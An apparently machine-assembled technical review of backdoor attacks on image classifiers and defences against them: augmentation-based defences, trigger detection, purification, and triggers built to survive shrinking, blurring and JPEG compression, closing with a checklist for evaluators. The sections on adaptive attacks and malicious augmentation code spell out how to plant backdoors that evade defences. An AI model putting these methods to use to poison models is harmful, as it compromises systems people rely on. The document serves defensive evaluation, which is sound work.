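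Tejankar and colleagues then looked into why i-CutMix works, using Rottweilers as the target class. The attack succeeded on 28.5% of images without i-CutMix and 5.4% with it. Pasting pieces of other photographs without mixing the training targets lowered the rate further, to 2.1%. But the rate was 26.9% with pasted black boxes and 29.9% with boxes of random noise.

This suggests that CutMix does more than cut up or cover the patch, because a black box covers a patch just as well. Tejankar and colleagues think that pieces of real photographs train the network to use the whole picture rather than rely on any small region. In support, they found that i-CutMix also reduced the influence of small regions in clean images, by 71.3% in one network and 45.4% in another. The pasted pieces may also carry the trigger into pictures of other classes, which a black box cannot do.

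*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) uses this second idea to defend semi-supervised learning, in which only some of the images have labels. It applies mixup to spread the trigger over images of every class. But its other two steps, one of which blurs the images, had already cut attack success from 90% to 1% before mixup was added, so the result doesn't show that mixup alone would have stopped the attack.

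Attackers have since found ways to exploit augmentation. In the Noisy Alignment attack of Chen, Gui and colleagues, each poisoned image combines a picture from the target class with an unrelated picture that carries the trigger. Random cropping sometimes puts the target-class picture in one view and the picture with the trigger in the other. The model then learns to represent the two similarly, because the training treats them as views of the same photograph. The attack succeeded on 65% to 97% of ImageNet-100 test images, depending on the training method.

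The developer can stop this attack by limiting the crops, but this makes the model much less accurate. When Chen, Gui and colleagues required every crop to cover at least 80% of the image, the attack's success rate fell from 82.3% to 0.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 66.1% to 42.9%. Removing random crops altogether lowered accuracy to 36.1%. Contrastive learning needs strong crops to learn well, so the developer can't easily give them up, even though the attacker exploits them.

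Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, extended backdoor attacks to networks that sort unlabelled images into groups. They chose triggers that remain recognisable after cropping, resizing, flipping and colour changes, and put them in random places. They argue that training reinforces such a trigger in two ways, by matching the two views of each image and by requiring both views to fall in the same group. The attack substantially disrupted the grouping of triggered images, though the amount varied between datasets. On ImageNet-10, an unpoisoned network lost only 0.5 points of accuracy when the triggers were added to its images, so the patches themselves were not hiding much of the picture.

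### Augmentation code that plants a backdoor

Developers usually use augmentation software that someone else wrote, and that software can change every training image and sometimes the labels. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance and colleagues showed that malicious augmentation code can plant a backdoor even if the original dataset is clean.

The simplest attack applies an ordinary transformation to some images and relabels them as the target class. On CIFAR-10, a 45-degree rotation or a blur activated the backdoor every time, and clean accuracy stayed within 0.25 percentage points of the normal 94.43%. CutMix also worked as a trigger, with a success rate above 99%. Training also included ordinary random flips and shifts, which did not prevent the attack. Although a later augmentation step can hide a patch, it doesn't usually undo a rotation.

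The second attack leaves the labels unchanged. The attacker trains a generative network, which makes new training images from existing ones, to add the trigger to some of the images it makes for the target class. On handwritten digits, the backdoor worked on up to 99.65% of triggered images, but clean accuracy dropped from 99.25% to 83.30%, which a developer would probably notice. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) is about clean-label attacks that target generated images without controlling the generator.

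The third attack is the hardest to see in the data. AugMix is a standard method that blends several randomly altered versions of an image. The malicious version instead picks its settings so that ordinary, correctly labelled images move the network's weights in nearly the same direction as poisoned images would. After only ten such batches, the backdoor worked on 95.77% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, and clean accuracy was 79.10%, compared with 83.83% for normal AugMix.

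Inspecting the dataset would reveal none of these attacks. Comparing labels before and after augmentation would expose the first, unless the augmentation method normally changes labels, as CutMix does. Looking at the generated images might expose the second, but reading the code would not, because the harmful behaviour is in the generator's weights. In the AugMix attack, the images and labels look normal, but the source code contains an extra optimisation step, which also slows training noticeably.

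## Combining augmented fine-tuning with input preprocessing

A developer who suspects that a network trained by someone else contains a backdoor can repair the network, preprocess its input images, or do both.

The usual repair is fine-tuning, which means training the network a little longer on clean images. The trigger never appears in those images, so the network isn't directly trained to ignore it. Fine-tuning removes a backdoor only as a side effect, if it changes the weights enough to break the link between the trigger and the target class. A network that already classifies the clean images correctly has little to learn from them, so its weights may barely change. Augmentation makes the images harder to classify, which probably changes the weights more.

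Augmentation can make fine-tuning much better at removing a backdoor. In *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense*, Yue, Xia and colleagues (2022) tested several repair methods on CIFAR-10 with and without random crops and flips. Each method used 2,500 clean images, 5% of the training set, and trained for 20 epochs (passes through the images). One method, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), fine-tunes a copy of the network and then trains the original to focus on the same parts of each image as the copy. Against an attack with a 3-by-3 patch in the corner, NAD left the attack success rate at 91.1% without augmentation and 5.1% with it.

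A clean-label attack that adds faint stripes to the whole picture was harder to remove. Adding augmentation to NAD lowered the attack's success rate from 84.3% to 6.8%, but adding it to plain fine-tuning lowered the rate only from 96.7% to 68.2%. Clean accuracy hardly changed in either case. Yue and colleagues' own method, which first reconstructs the trigger, reduced the success rate to 1.7% without augmentation and 3.6% with it, but clean accuracy fell from 84.6% to about 73%.

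A backdoor may also be easier to remove if the original training used augmentation. When Yue and colleagues trained the network on the striped trigger with crops and flips, the attack worked on 97.9% of images. Augmented fine-tuning then reduced this to 2.6%, compared with 68.2% when the original training had no augmentation. They also trained the augmented network for twice as many epochs, which may explain part of the difference.

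### Searching for the best operations

In *DEEPSWEEP*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested 71 image operations, including rotations, compression, noise and artificial fog. They used the best ones both to fine-tune the network and to process incoming images.

They chose the operations using three backdoored networks. Two classified CIFAR-10 images and had computed triggers. One of these triggers was L2-bounded, which limits the overall size of the change and made it invisible. The other was L0-bounded, which limits the number of altered pixels, and it formed a visible patch in the corner. The third network recognised celebrities from a collection called PubFig, and its trigger was a watermark across the whole photograph. The search had four steps:

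1. Apply each operation to 200 clean and 200 triggered images for each network, and keep the operation only if clean accuracy stays above 70% on all three networks.
2. Rank the remaining operations by average attack success rate and keep the best six.
3. Apply all six to 10,000 clean images, and fine-tune each network on the results for five epochs.
4. Try different combinations of the six on images given to the fine-tuned networks, and keep the combination with the lowest average attack success rate.

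Three of the six operations were versions of a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of those around it. Unlike a Gaussian blur, a median filter can erase a small patch completely. On a plain background away from the image's edge, a 3-by-3 square covers at most nine of the 25 pixels in a 5-by-5 window, so the middle value always comes from the background. The other three operations distorted the image as a lens would, shrank and padded it much as ShrinkPad does, or randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled it.

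Even the most effective single operation, the random shift, rotation and rescaling, reduced the average attack success rate only from 98.8% to 58.3%. For incoming images, Qiu and colleagues chose to apply two of the median filters and then this random transformation.

The next table separates the effects of fine-tuning and preprocessing. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy.

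| Trigger | No defence | Preprocessing alone | Fine-tuning alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-bounded, CIFAR-10 | 98.5% / 90.0% | 42.0% / 61.0% | 39.0% / 78.5% | 18.0% / 81.0% |
| L0-bounded, CIFAR-10 | 99.0% / 89.5% | 13.5% / 64.5% | 11.0% / 80.0% | 8.0% / 82.5% |
| Watermark, PubFig | 100% / 96.0% | 36.0% / 40.0% | 0% / 90.0% | 1.0% / 91.0% |

Preprocessing alone made the networks much less accurate because they had not learned to recognise such distorted images. The comparison somewhat overstates this loss of accuracy, since it applied all six operations to the incoming images, while the final defence applies only three. After fine-tuning, the networks were slightly more accurate on processed images than on ordinary ones.

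Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the defence's effect on the watermark trigger. But on another PubFig network, whose trigger was a coloured square, fine-tuning alone left the attack success rate at 100%, and adding preprocessing cut it to 1.5%. A defender who doesn't know which trigger to expect therefore has good reason to use both.

### How well the combination generalises

Qiu and colleagues tested the result on five other attacks that they had kept out of the search. The table compares the combined defence with ShrinkPad-4, again giving the attack success rate and then clean accuracy. In the all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the model label each image as the next class in the list instead of one fixed class.

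| Attack | No defence | ShrinkPad-4 | Fine-tuning and preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 83.0% | 100% / 72.0% | 4.5% / 78.5% |
| Square, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 88.0% | 7.5% / 80.0% | 4.0% / 78.0% |
| Square, PubFig | 100% / 95.5% | 1.5% / 94.0% | 1.5% / 87.0% |
| *BadNets*, GTSRB | 98.5% / 96.0% | 8.0% / 94.5% | 3.5% / 90.5% |
| *BadNets* all-to-all, CIFAR-10 | 67.0% / 87.5% | 13.0% / 62.5% | 2.0% / 76.5% |

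ShrinkPad-4 was about as effective against the square triggers, and it reduced accuracy less on faces and traffic signs. It did nothing against the CIFAR-10 watermark and almost nothing against the PubFig one, which still worked on 99.5% of images. The L0-bounded patch also still worked on 98.5%, even though it sits in a corner. Fine-tuning is therefore most worthwhile when the trigger might be something other than a simple patch.

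Across all eight attacks, the combined defence reduced the average attack success rate from 95.4% to 5.3%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 90.7% to 83.1%. The invisible L2-bounded trigger accounts for much of the remaining attack success, and the average success rate over the other seven attacks is 3.5%.

These percentages come from samples of 200 images. The 18% for the L2-bounded trigger is 36 images, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 13% to 24%, which is clearly better than the 39% for fine-tuning alone. But there is only weak evidence that three preprocessing operations stop this trigger better than all six, because the difference is five images. Picking the best of many combinations on such small samples also tends to overstate how well it works, so the five attacks outside the search are a fairer test.

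Fine-tuning without strong augmentation did much worse in the same experiments. Qiu and colleagues tried fine-pruning, which removes neurons that clean images rarely activate, and then fine-tuned the pruned networks for one epoch. The fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 2.0% to 54.5% on GTSRB and from 19.5% to 65.0% for the CIFAR-10 watermark. They suggest that the networks had relearned the trigger's features. A defender who has a known trigger to test with should therefore measure the attack success rate again after each stage of a repair.

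They usually won't have one, and the search requires backdoored networks with known triggers. A defender can reuse the six operations that Qiu and colleagues found, but can't be sure they will work against a different kind of trigger. Qiu and colleagues exclude triggers that are real objects, such as a special pair of glasses, from the defence's scope.

### Detecting triggers by corrupting the image

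A defender who can't retrain the network may be able to detect triggered images instead. As the earlier experiments with squares showed, some distortions destroy a trigger while others ruin the picture and leave the trigger working. Predictions on clean images tend to degrade more evenly across distortions. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces TeCo, the detector included in BackdoorBench, which uses this difference to identify triggered images. TeCo needs only the network's predicted labels, not clean images or access to the weights.

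TeCo applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at severities from 1 to 5. For each kind, it records the lowest severity at which the label changes, or 6 if the label never changes. The image's score is the standard deviation of these numbers:

score = √[ (1/K) Σ (s_k − s̄)² ]

K is the number of kinds of corruption, s_k is the severity recorded for kind k, and s̄ is the average severity. TeCo flags the image if the score is above a chosen threshold.

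In a hypothetical test with five kinds of corruption, an ordinary photograph of a frog might lose its label at severities 3, 4, 3, 4 and 3, for a score of 0.49. With a trigger added, the photograph might keep the label "deer" at every severity of two kinds of noise and a brightness change, but lose it under the mildest blur and JPEG compression. The recorded numbers would be 6, 6, 6, 1 and 1, for a score of 2.45.

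Liu and colleagues tested TeCo on seven attacks, five datasets and several networks. They measured its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. TeCo averaged 0.943 and was much more consistent across triggers than STRIP, an older detector that overlays other images on the suspect image. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, for instance, TeCo scored 0.915 for *WaNet*'s warping trigger and STRIP scored 0.395. TeCo's lowest score was 0.682, for a *BadNets* patch in a small vision transformer.

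Even when a detector has a good AUROC, the defender still has to choose a threshold. With a fixed threshold of 1, TeCo classified about 79% of images correctly in tests where almost half the images were triggered. Most systems would receive far fewer triggered images, so false alarms would matter more.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested TeCo on vision transformers in *DetectViT* and measured AUROCs of 0.63, 0.51 and 0.89 against three attacks, with false alarms on 40% to 62% of clean images. Liu and colleagues had reported an average AUROC of 0.985 for a large transformer, but against more general attacks. Huang and colleagues used patches optimised for the targeted networks, which may explain the gap.

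In the best of those three cases, TeCo caught 99.2% of triggered images and falsely flagged 39.5% of clean ones. If one image in a thousand carried a trigger, TeCo would flag about 99 triggered images and 39,500 clean ones in every 100,000. That is too many to check by hand, and rejecting them all would make the system nearly useless.

Huang and colleagues' own detector caught every triggered image from the same attack and falsely flagged 0.17% of clean ones. It examines a transformer's attention heads instead of corrupting the image. These heads normally look at different parts of a picture, but a patch trigger tends to draw nearly all of them to the same place, and a faint pattern over the whole image makes some heads focus much more narrowly than others. The detector measures both effects and sets its thresholds using 64 to 128 clean images, which can come from an unrelated dataset. It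 did worst against a backdoor in the network's final classification layer, catching 90.8% of triggered images and falsely flagging 5.9% of clean ones.

Other successors also watch how the prediction responds to a disturbance, but they disturb something different. SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values, because a triggered image often keeps its label as it gets brighter. *TED++* (2025) points out that pixel values can't go above 255, which limits how far they can be scaled. *IBD-PSC* (2024) instead amplifies the network's weights and flags an image if the network remains confident in its original label. This avoids the pixel limit but requires access to the weights.

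Object detectors need a different test because one picture can contain many objects, and a trigger can make an object disappear from the results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, argue that corrupting every pixel in the same way ignores the difference between objects and background. Their method faintly blends new backgrounds into the picture. The detector's confidence in an object created by a trigger stays almost constant as the background changes, while its confidence in ordinary objects varies. Confidence in some real objects, such as stop signs, is also stable, so the method compares suspicious objects with reference pictures before flagging them. To find triggers that hide objects, it adds new objects to the foreground and looks for unusually unstable results.

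### Rebuilding the image with a generative model

Generative purification damages the trigger and then uses an image-generating model to repair the picture. Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *SemPurify*, blur each image and restore it with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. A description of the original image's content guides the restoration. Against five attacks, this reduced the average success rate to 1.2% on CIFAR-10, 2.4% on GTSRB and 3.2% on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.4% to 86.3%, and the network classified 85.0% of the purified triggered images correctly, so the restoration had kept most of the content. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy repaint one region at a time and repair only the regions that change the label when repainted. Purification does not stop every attack. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor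 Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* reports that its trigger still worked on 78.3% of images in a CIFAR-10 experiment after DataElixir, an earlier diffusion-based method, had purified them.

### Choosing by access and cost

A developer who rents a classifier through an online service may see only its labels. ShrinkPad is the fastest option in that case, at about 0.005 seconds per image in Yu and colleagues' tests, and may be enough if small patches are the main concern. Yu and colleagues' own method covers more kinds of trigger, but it took 0.51 seconds per image and needs suitable hardware, using 5.8 gigabytes of graphics memory in their tests. TeCo can require 75 extra predictions per image, so a service that charges for each prediction could cost up to 76 times as much. Huang and colleagues measured 1.8 to 4.3 seconds per image for TeCo, on different hardware from Yu and colleagues'.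 Testing fewer severities of each corruption saves time and usually made little difference to detection in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but using fewer kinds of corruption made detection worse.

Detection is more practical than repair when a defender has access to the network's internals but few clean images. Huang and colleagues' detector added almost nothing to the running time because it uses attention weights that the network computes anyway. It works only on suitably designed transformers, but *IBD-PSC* is an alternative for other networks.

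Repair becomes realistic when the developer can change the weights and has enough trusted images. When Yue and colleagues supplied only 500 images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, plain fine-tuning and NAD barely weakened a *BadNets* attack. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) also concludes that reliable repair still depends heavily on adequate clean data. Qiu and colleagues used 10,000 images, which is a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set but almost as many as the 11,070 in PubFig's. Someone with that much trusted data should consider training a new network. If that is too expensive, they can fine-tune the existing one once, for five epochs, and then apply three simple operations to each incoming image.

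The developer must also decide how to handle a suspicious image. A content moderation system can send it to a person, so detection may be enough. A car must read road signs immediately, which favours repair or purification. Purifying only the images that a detector flags would leave most clean images untouched, but the trigger gets through whenever the detector misses it. DataElixir works this way, and in Yu and colleagues' Imagenette tests a blended pattern still succeeded on 96.7% of images.

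## Testing a defence against triggers made to withstand it

Most of the experiments so far used triggers that nobody had designed to get past the defence. ShrinkPad-4 cut the success rate of Li and colleagues' square from 100% to 1.6%, but an attacker who guesses that a system shrinks its inputs can look for a trigger that survives shrinking. R_T(S) is the attack success rate that remains when transformation T follows the trigger-adding process S, so

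highest R_T(S) among tested triggers ≤ highest R_T(S) among available triggers

because the tested triggers are only some of those available. A test with ordinary triggers therefore gives an upper bound on protection. The 1.6% means that ShrinkPad-4 stops at most 98.4% of attempts by an attacker who picks the best available trigger, and the true figure could be close to zero.

Even attacks without a backdoor can work much better when the attacker knows about the defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studies small image changes that mislead an AI agent looking at web pages. With JPEG compression as the defence, the agent's accuracy on manipulated pages was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the compression and 8.3% when they did. With added random noise as the defence, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%.

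Many researchers don't test their backdoor defences against an attacker who adapts to them. Abad and colleagues found that about 67% of defence papers at security conferences and about 55% of those at AI conferences considered such an attacker. The five attacks that researchers tested most often all date from 2021 or earlier.

Some ways of adapting a trigger are simple. A patch copied into all four corners survives a flip, a coarse checkerboard can survive smoothing that erases a fine one, and an attacker who controls the encoder can protect a trigger from compression. Three other approaches work against a wider range of operations, and they need different kinds of access.

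### Training on transformed poisoned images

An attacker can prepare the network for a defence by showing it, during training, the forms that the trigger will take after the defence has altered it. Li and colleagues write the aim as

min_w E_θ [ E_(x,y) [ L(C(x; w), y) ] ]

Here w denotes the network's weights, C(x; w) is its prediction for image x, and the loss L measures how badly that prediction fits the label y. The inner average covers the benign and poisoned images, and each poisoned image first goes through a transformation with settings θ. The outer average covers all the settings the attacker expects, such as whether the defender mirrors the image, how far they shrink it and where they place it. If training makes this average small, the network has learned to respond to the trigger in most of those forms.

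Averaging over every setting would take too long, so Li and colleagues drew random settings for each poisoned image, using flips and shrinking by up to 4 pixels. The table gives attack success rates under ShrinkPad-4 for an ordinary trigger and for one trained this way.

| Attack | VGG-19, ordinary → trained | ResNet-34, ordinary → trained |
|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* square | 1.6% → 100% | 1.5% → 100% |
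| Faint square | 1.8% → 98.7% | 1.8% → 99.5% |
| Clean-label trigger | 3.7% → 90.9% | 4.8% → 98.7% |

On VGG-19, the trained clean-label trigger worked on 86.0% of images with no defence, 90.9% with ShrinkPad-4 and 97.2% with ShrinkPad-2, so the defence helped the attacker. A likely reason is that most of the poisoned images had been shrunk, so the network learned the shrunken trigger better than the full-size one.

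The training also worked when Li and colleagues printed some triggered CIFAR-10 images and photographed them from different distances. The network with the trained trigger labelled every picture "deer", while the ordinary backdoored network labelled each one correctly. They show only a handful of pictures, too few to give a reliable success rate.

In principle, this attack needs access only to the training data, because the attacker can transform the poisoned images before submitting them. Li and colleagues tested it under conditions somewhat more favourable to the attacker. They stamped the trigger after the training software's random crops, which an outside contributor can't arrange, and poisoned a quarter of the training set in the *BadNets* case.

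This protects the trigger only within the range of settings used in training. When the defender shrank images by more than 4 pixels, the success rate of all three attacks fell sharply. The attacker can train for a wider range, but then fewer poisoned images cover each combination of size and position. An image shrunk by k pixels has (k + 1)² possible positions, so shrinking by 0 to 4 pixels gives 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25 = 55 combinations, and shrinking by 0 to 8 gives 285. The clean-label attack used 1,250 poisoned images. If each image kept a single random combination, each combination would have about 23 images for the narrow range and about four for the wide one.

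The *BadNets* attack had about 12,500 poisoned images, or about 22 for each arrangement in the wide range, even if flips double the number of arrangements. Consistent with this, widening the range left the *BadNets* attack's success rate at about 100% but weakened the clean-label attack. Li and colleagues also attribute that weakening to a shortage of poisoned images.

Yu and colleagues tested a transformation-trained patch on three datasets, using ShrinkPad and their own blur-and-restore method.

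| Dataset | Ordinary patch after ShrinkPad | Trained patch, no defence | Trained patch after ShrinkPad | Trained patch after blurring and restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9% | 100% | 91.1% | 0.1% |
| GTSRB | 3.3% | 100% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Imagenette | 1.1% | 69.1% | 85.3% | 7.3% |

ShrinkPad again made the attack more successful on Imagenette. Its apparent success on GTSRB may have occurred because the transformed training did not prepare that network for this version of ShrinkPad. The network's clean accuracy fell from 97.9% to 43.9% under ShrinkPad, much as it did for the network with an ordinary patch. On CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, the networks with the trained patch lost at most about 3 points of clean accuracy, so they had evidently learned to handle shrunken images.

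Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 10.1% for the same kind of attack on CIFAR-10, which is also very different from the 91.1% in the table. A mismatch between the training and defence settings could explain this too. An evaluator who ran only the weaker version of the attack might wrongly conclude that ShrinkPad withstands adaptive attackers.

### Training the network to disregard compression

An attacker who runs the training can change the training objective as well as the images. In *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Wang and colleagues train the network on triggered images and compressed copies of them. Training penalises the network for wrong labels and for any difference between its internal representations of an image and of the compressed copy, so it learns to respond to both in nearly the same way.

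The paper's headline result is that common attacks succeed less than 10% of the time after compression and its own more than 97%. Those figures hold for a noise trigger on CIFAR-10, but the results for other triggers are less dramatic. The next table gives success rates after JPEG compression at quality 50. The VGGFace networks distinguish 100 people.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, ordinary → compression-resistant | VGGFace, ordinary → compression-resistant |
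|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 6.6% → 98.8% | 11.5% → 81.8% |
| The word "TEST" | 85.6% → 99.4% | 96.1% → 99.5% |
| Pattern computed from the network | 54.7% → 99.7% | 96.6% → 99.7% |

The word "TEST" survived compression well without any special training, as large, plain triggers usually do. A defender who tested JPEG compression only against the noise trigger would have thought it an excellent defence, even though an attacker could get past it by writing a word on the picture.

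The training also helped against compression formats it had not included. When Xue and colleagues used only JPEG in training, the noise trigger on CIFAR-10 worked on 67.9% of images after JPEG2000 compression and 72.4% after WebP, compared with 6.2% and 4.0% for an ordinary noise trigger. On VGGFace, the JPEG-trained attack reached 66.3% and 68.8%. Switching formats would therefore reduce the attack's success but not stop it.

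As with shrinking, the attack's success depended on how heavily the images were compressed. On CIFAR-10, the attack remained nearly as effective at JPEG qualities above 30. On VGGFace, the noise trigger did poorly below quality 50, the setting used in training. Xue and colleagues consider this a small problem for the attacker, who wouldn't want to compress images that heavily. But the defender may choose the setting, and would then need to know how well the classifier works on clean faces at such low quality.

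This attack requires control of the training process, so it threatens people who download or buy a finished network. A developer who collects images and trains the network themselves would not apply the penalty, but they could still train on compressed poisoned images contributed by an attacker. Those images may account for much of the effect. Xue and colleagues introduced the penalty and the compressed images together. The frequency-domain attack in *Check Your Other Door!* also survived JPEG compression once there were enough poisoned images and the training included compression.

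With 1,000 uncompressed poisoned images and 300 compressed ones, the noise trigger worked on 75.0% of CIFAR-10 images after JPEG compression. Raising the number of compressed images to 600 increased the rate to 95.0%. Clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the unpoisoned network's 84.4%.

### Triggers that the operations leave intact

The attacker can also choose a property of the image that common operations hardly change. This requires no prediction of the defender's settings.

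Jiang and colleagues use a uniform colour shift, which adds the same vector t to the colour of every pixel. Moving or mirroring the picture doesn't affect it. Resizing and blurring replace pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours, and if the weights w_i add up to 1, then

Σ w_i (p_i + t) = Σ w_i p_i + t

where the p_i are the original pixel colours. The averaged picture is therefore shifted by exactly t, unless some values have hit the top or bottom of the scale.

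JPEG also preserves such a shift. Shifting every value in an 8-by-8 block by one step changes only the coefficient for the block's average brightness or colour, F(0,0), by 8. At quality 75 with the standard tables, JPEG divides this coefficient by 8 for brightness or 9 for colour, then rounds the result. The rounding can therefore change the block's average by at most about half a step on the 255-step scale.

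The attacker in this case only contributes data and knows nothing about the developer's network. Jiang and colleagues searched for a shift that a partly trained stand-in network learns easily, while limiting how unnatural the pictures could look, and poisoned 5% of the training images. They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 against ShrinkPad, JPEG compression and the defence by Qiu and colleagues that combines fine-tuning with preprocessing.

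| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning and preprocessing | ShrinkPad-2 | JPEG, quality 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | 100.0% | 54.6% | 75.2% | 41.6% |
| Blended pattern | 96.0% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 16.7% |
| *WaNet* warping | 96.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% | 13.1% |
| Instagram-style filter | 99.1% | 85.6% | 92.6% | 23.2% |
| Uniform colour shift | 97.6% | 87.6% | 93.6% | 96.9% |

With the colour shift, clean accuracy was 89.8% without a defence, 85.5% after fine-tuning and preprocessing, 86.2% with ShrinkPad and 81.8% with JPEG. JPEG compression therefore lowered accuracy by 8 points and gave almost no protection. The photo filter also changes the whole image, but it mostly failed after compression, so changing the whole image is not enough to make a trigger robust.

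ShrinkPad could have been stronger, since it shrank the images by 2 pixels instead of 4. The combined defence left the *BadNets* patch working on 54.6% of images, compared with 3.5% in Qiu and colleagues' original tests of a *BadNets* attack on traffic signs. Jiang and colleagues followed Qiu and colleagues in choosing the operations, and it isn't clear why the results differ so much. The colour shift is clearly more robust than the other triggers in the table, but its success rates might be lower where these defences work better.

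A defender can also adapt to the colour shift. Jiang and colleagues shifted the colours of each incoming image at random and repeated the experiment 50 times. The attack success rate fell a lot in some runs and stayed high in others. The defence helped only when the random shift went in the opposite direction to the trigger's, and it sometimes made the attack more successful. Randomly varying hue and saturation during training did little better, leaving success rates between 82% and 97% on CIFAR-10, depending on the colour space the attacker had used.

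*INK* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2023) uses as its trigger a high variance in an image's grey levels, which occurs when the picture has strong contrast. Some photographs naturally have high variance, so in the dirty-label version the attacker only has to relabel them as the target class. The attacker later activates the backdoor by raising a picture's contrast. A clean-label version alters some images but no labels. Both versions require access to the training data but not to the training process.

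Mirroring an image rearranges its pixels without changing their variance. Adding a black border usually keeps most of the variance and may increase it. If the border takes up a share r of the final image, and the picture inside has mean grey level m and variance V, then

variance after = (1 − r)V + r(1 − r)m²

ShrinkPad-4 adds a border that covers about 23% of the image. Ignoring the slight smoothing from shrinking, at least 77% of the variance remains, so an attacker who raises the contrast well above the threshold can still exceed it after the defence is applied. For a picture with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 60, the border would raise the standard deviation to about 73.

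Liu and colleagues tested five operations: noise, lens-like distortion, random shifts and rotations, shrinking with padding, and a median filter combined with downscaling. They did not test JPEG compression. On CIFAR-10, the dirty-label and clean-label versions both worked on 94% to 99% of images after each operation. On GTSRB, the dirty-label version worked on 87% to 98% of images and the clean-label version on 76% to 90%. Four of the five operations resemble those that Qiu and colleagues selected, but Liu and colleagues applied them one at a time and did not fine-tune the network.

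They also don't report clean accuracy after these operations, which matters a good deal for this trigger because the black border raises the variance of ordinary pictures too and could push some of them over the threshold. A high success rate might then arise partly because the network assigns many bordered images to the target class, whether or not the attacker has altered them.

Both kinds of trigger have an obvious counter. Subtracting each image's average colour cancels a uniform shift exactly if the defender works in the attacker's colour space, and rescaling every image to the same contrast removes differences in variance. The defender would have to train the network on images processed this way, and the network would lose any information about the objects that average colour and contrast had provided. Liu and colleagues accept that a defender could screen the training data for extreme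 values of common statistics, but point out that an attacker could pick a less obvious statistic.

*Lilith* (2026) takes a related approach, planting a backdoor that responds to a family of similar patterns. The triggers stayed active after flips, noise, JPEG compression, resizing, partial covering and changes in brightness or contrast, and the backdoor had little effect on accuracy on clean inputs. Defences that repaired the network's internal features generally weakened the attack more than defences that processed the input, but they often reduced accuracy more too.

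### Recent defences under adaptive attack

Yu and colleagues' method, which blurs and restores images, withstood the transformation-trained patch. However, that patch was trained to survive flips and shrinking, so it is an adaptive attack on ShrinkPad but not on this method. The same caution applies to Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's method of repainting suspicious regions, which reduced the trained patch's success rate to 4.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.2% on ImageNet-10.

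Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's method did worse against input-aware triggers, which differ from image to image and still worked on 16.3% of CIFAR-10 images. They also note that because the method tests regions separately, it may miss a weaker trigger when a stronger one keeps the label fixed. Two triggers in the same image succeeded only 3.5% of the time in their test, but they don't claim that this would hold for triggers designed to interact, which an attacker targeting the method would try first.

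The trigger in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* survived purification with DataElixir on CIFAR-10. It also worked on 51.2% of purified images in an ImageNet experiment and 81.5% in an experiment with celebrity faces.

*ODPure* (2026) presents a purification method for object detectors and tests it against a trigger that targets its weak point. The method corrupts a picture and rebuilds it with a diffusion model. A plain white patch may survive the corruption well enough for the model to restore it as part of the scene. With this trigger, an attack that makes a YOLO detector mislabel objects still succeeded 62.3% of the time on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Prospective users learn more from this result than they would from another low success rate against a standard patch.

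The defence in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) tries to separate poisoned training images from benign ones. Its adaptive tests assume that the attacker knows exactly how it works and uses fainter or partly hidden triggers in the poisoned images. Many of those images escaped detection, but these mostly had the weakest triggers, and the defence caught most of the images with strong triggers. To judge whether that is good enough, an evaluator has to train a model on the remaining images and measure how often a full-strength trigger works.

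### A checklist for the evaluator

An evaluation that takes adaptive attackers seriously needs the following, in addition to the measurements and controls for ordinary triggers.

1. State what access the attacker has. Someone who trains their own network should test triggers that an outsider can plant through the data, such as colour shifts and transformed patches. Someone who buys a finished network also has to consider attacks built into the training.
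2. Check that the adaptive trigger works. It should succeed with no defence, and again under the operation and settings it was prepared for. If it fails there, a low success rate under the defence says little.
3. Test severities beyond the attacker's range, then let the attacker train for the wider range and test again. A defence that shrinks images by 6 pixels may stop a trigger trained for 4, but the attacker can change that number too. The useful result is the attack success rate at the strongest setting the classifier can tolerate, after the attacker has prepared for that setting.
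4. Include operations that the attacker did not prepare for. Liu and colleagues tested LIRA, an attack whose training includes several image operations. On CIFAR-10 it worked on at least 96% of images after four of their five operations, but on only 13.5% after random noise, which they say its training had left out. On traffic signs, noise left it at 85.4%, so one dataset isn't enough to establish such a gap.
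5. If the defence chooses among operations at random, prepare the attack for the whole mixture and report each operation separately. Suppose a system picks one of four operations with equal probability, and the trigger survives one of them 98% of the time and the others 4% of the time. The average success rate is 27.5%, but an attacker who submits the same picture five times has a 76% chance of meeting the weak operation at least once.
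6. Report clean accuracy at every setting, for a network without a backdoor as well as for the backdoored ones. The transformed training in Yu and colleagues' tests shows why. ShrinkPad cost the network with the trained patch 3 points on CIFAR-10 and the one with an ordinary patch 30, so measuring only the first would make the defence look almost free.
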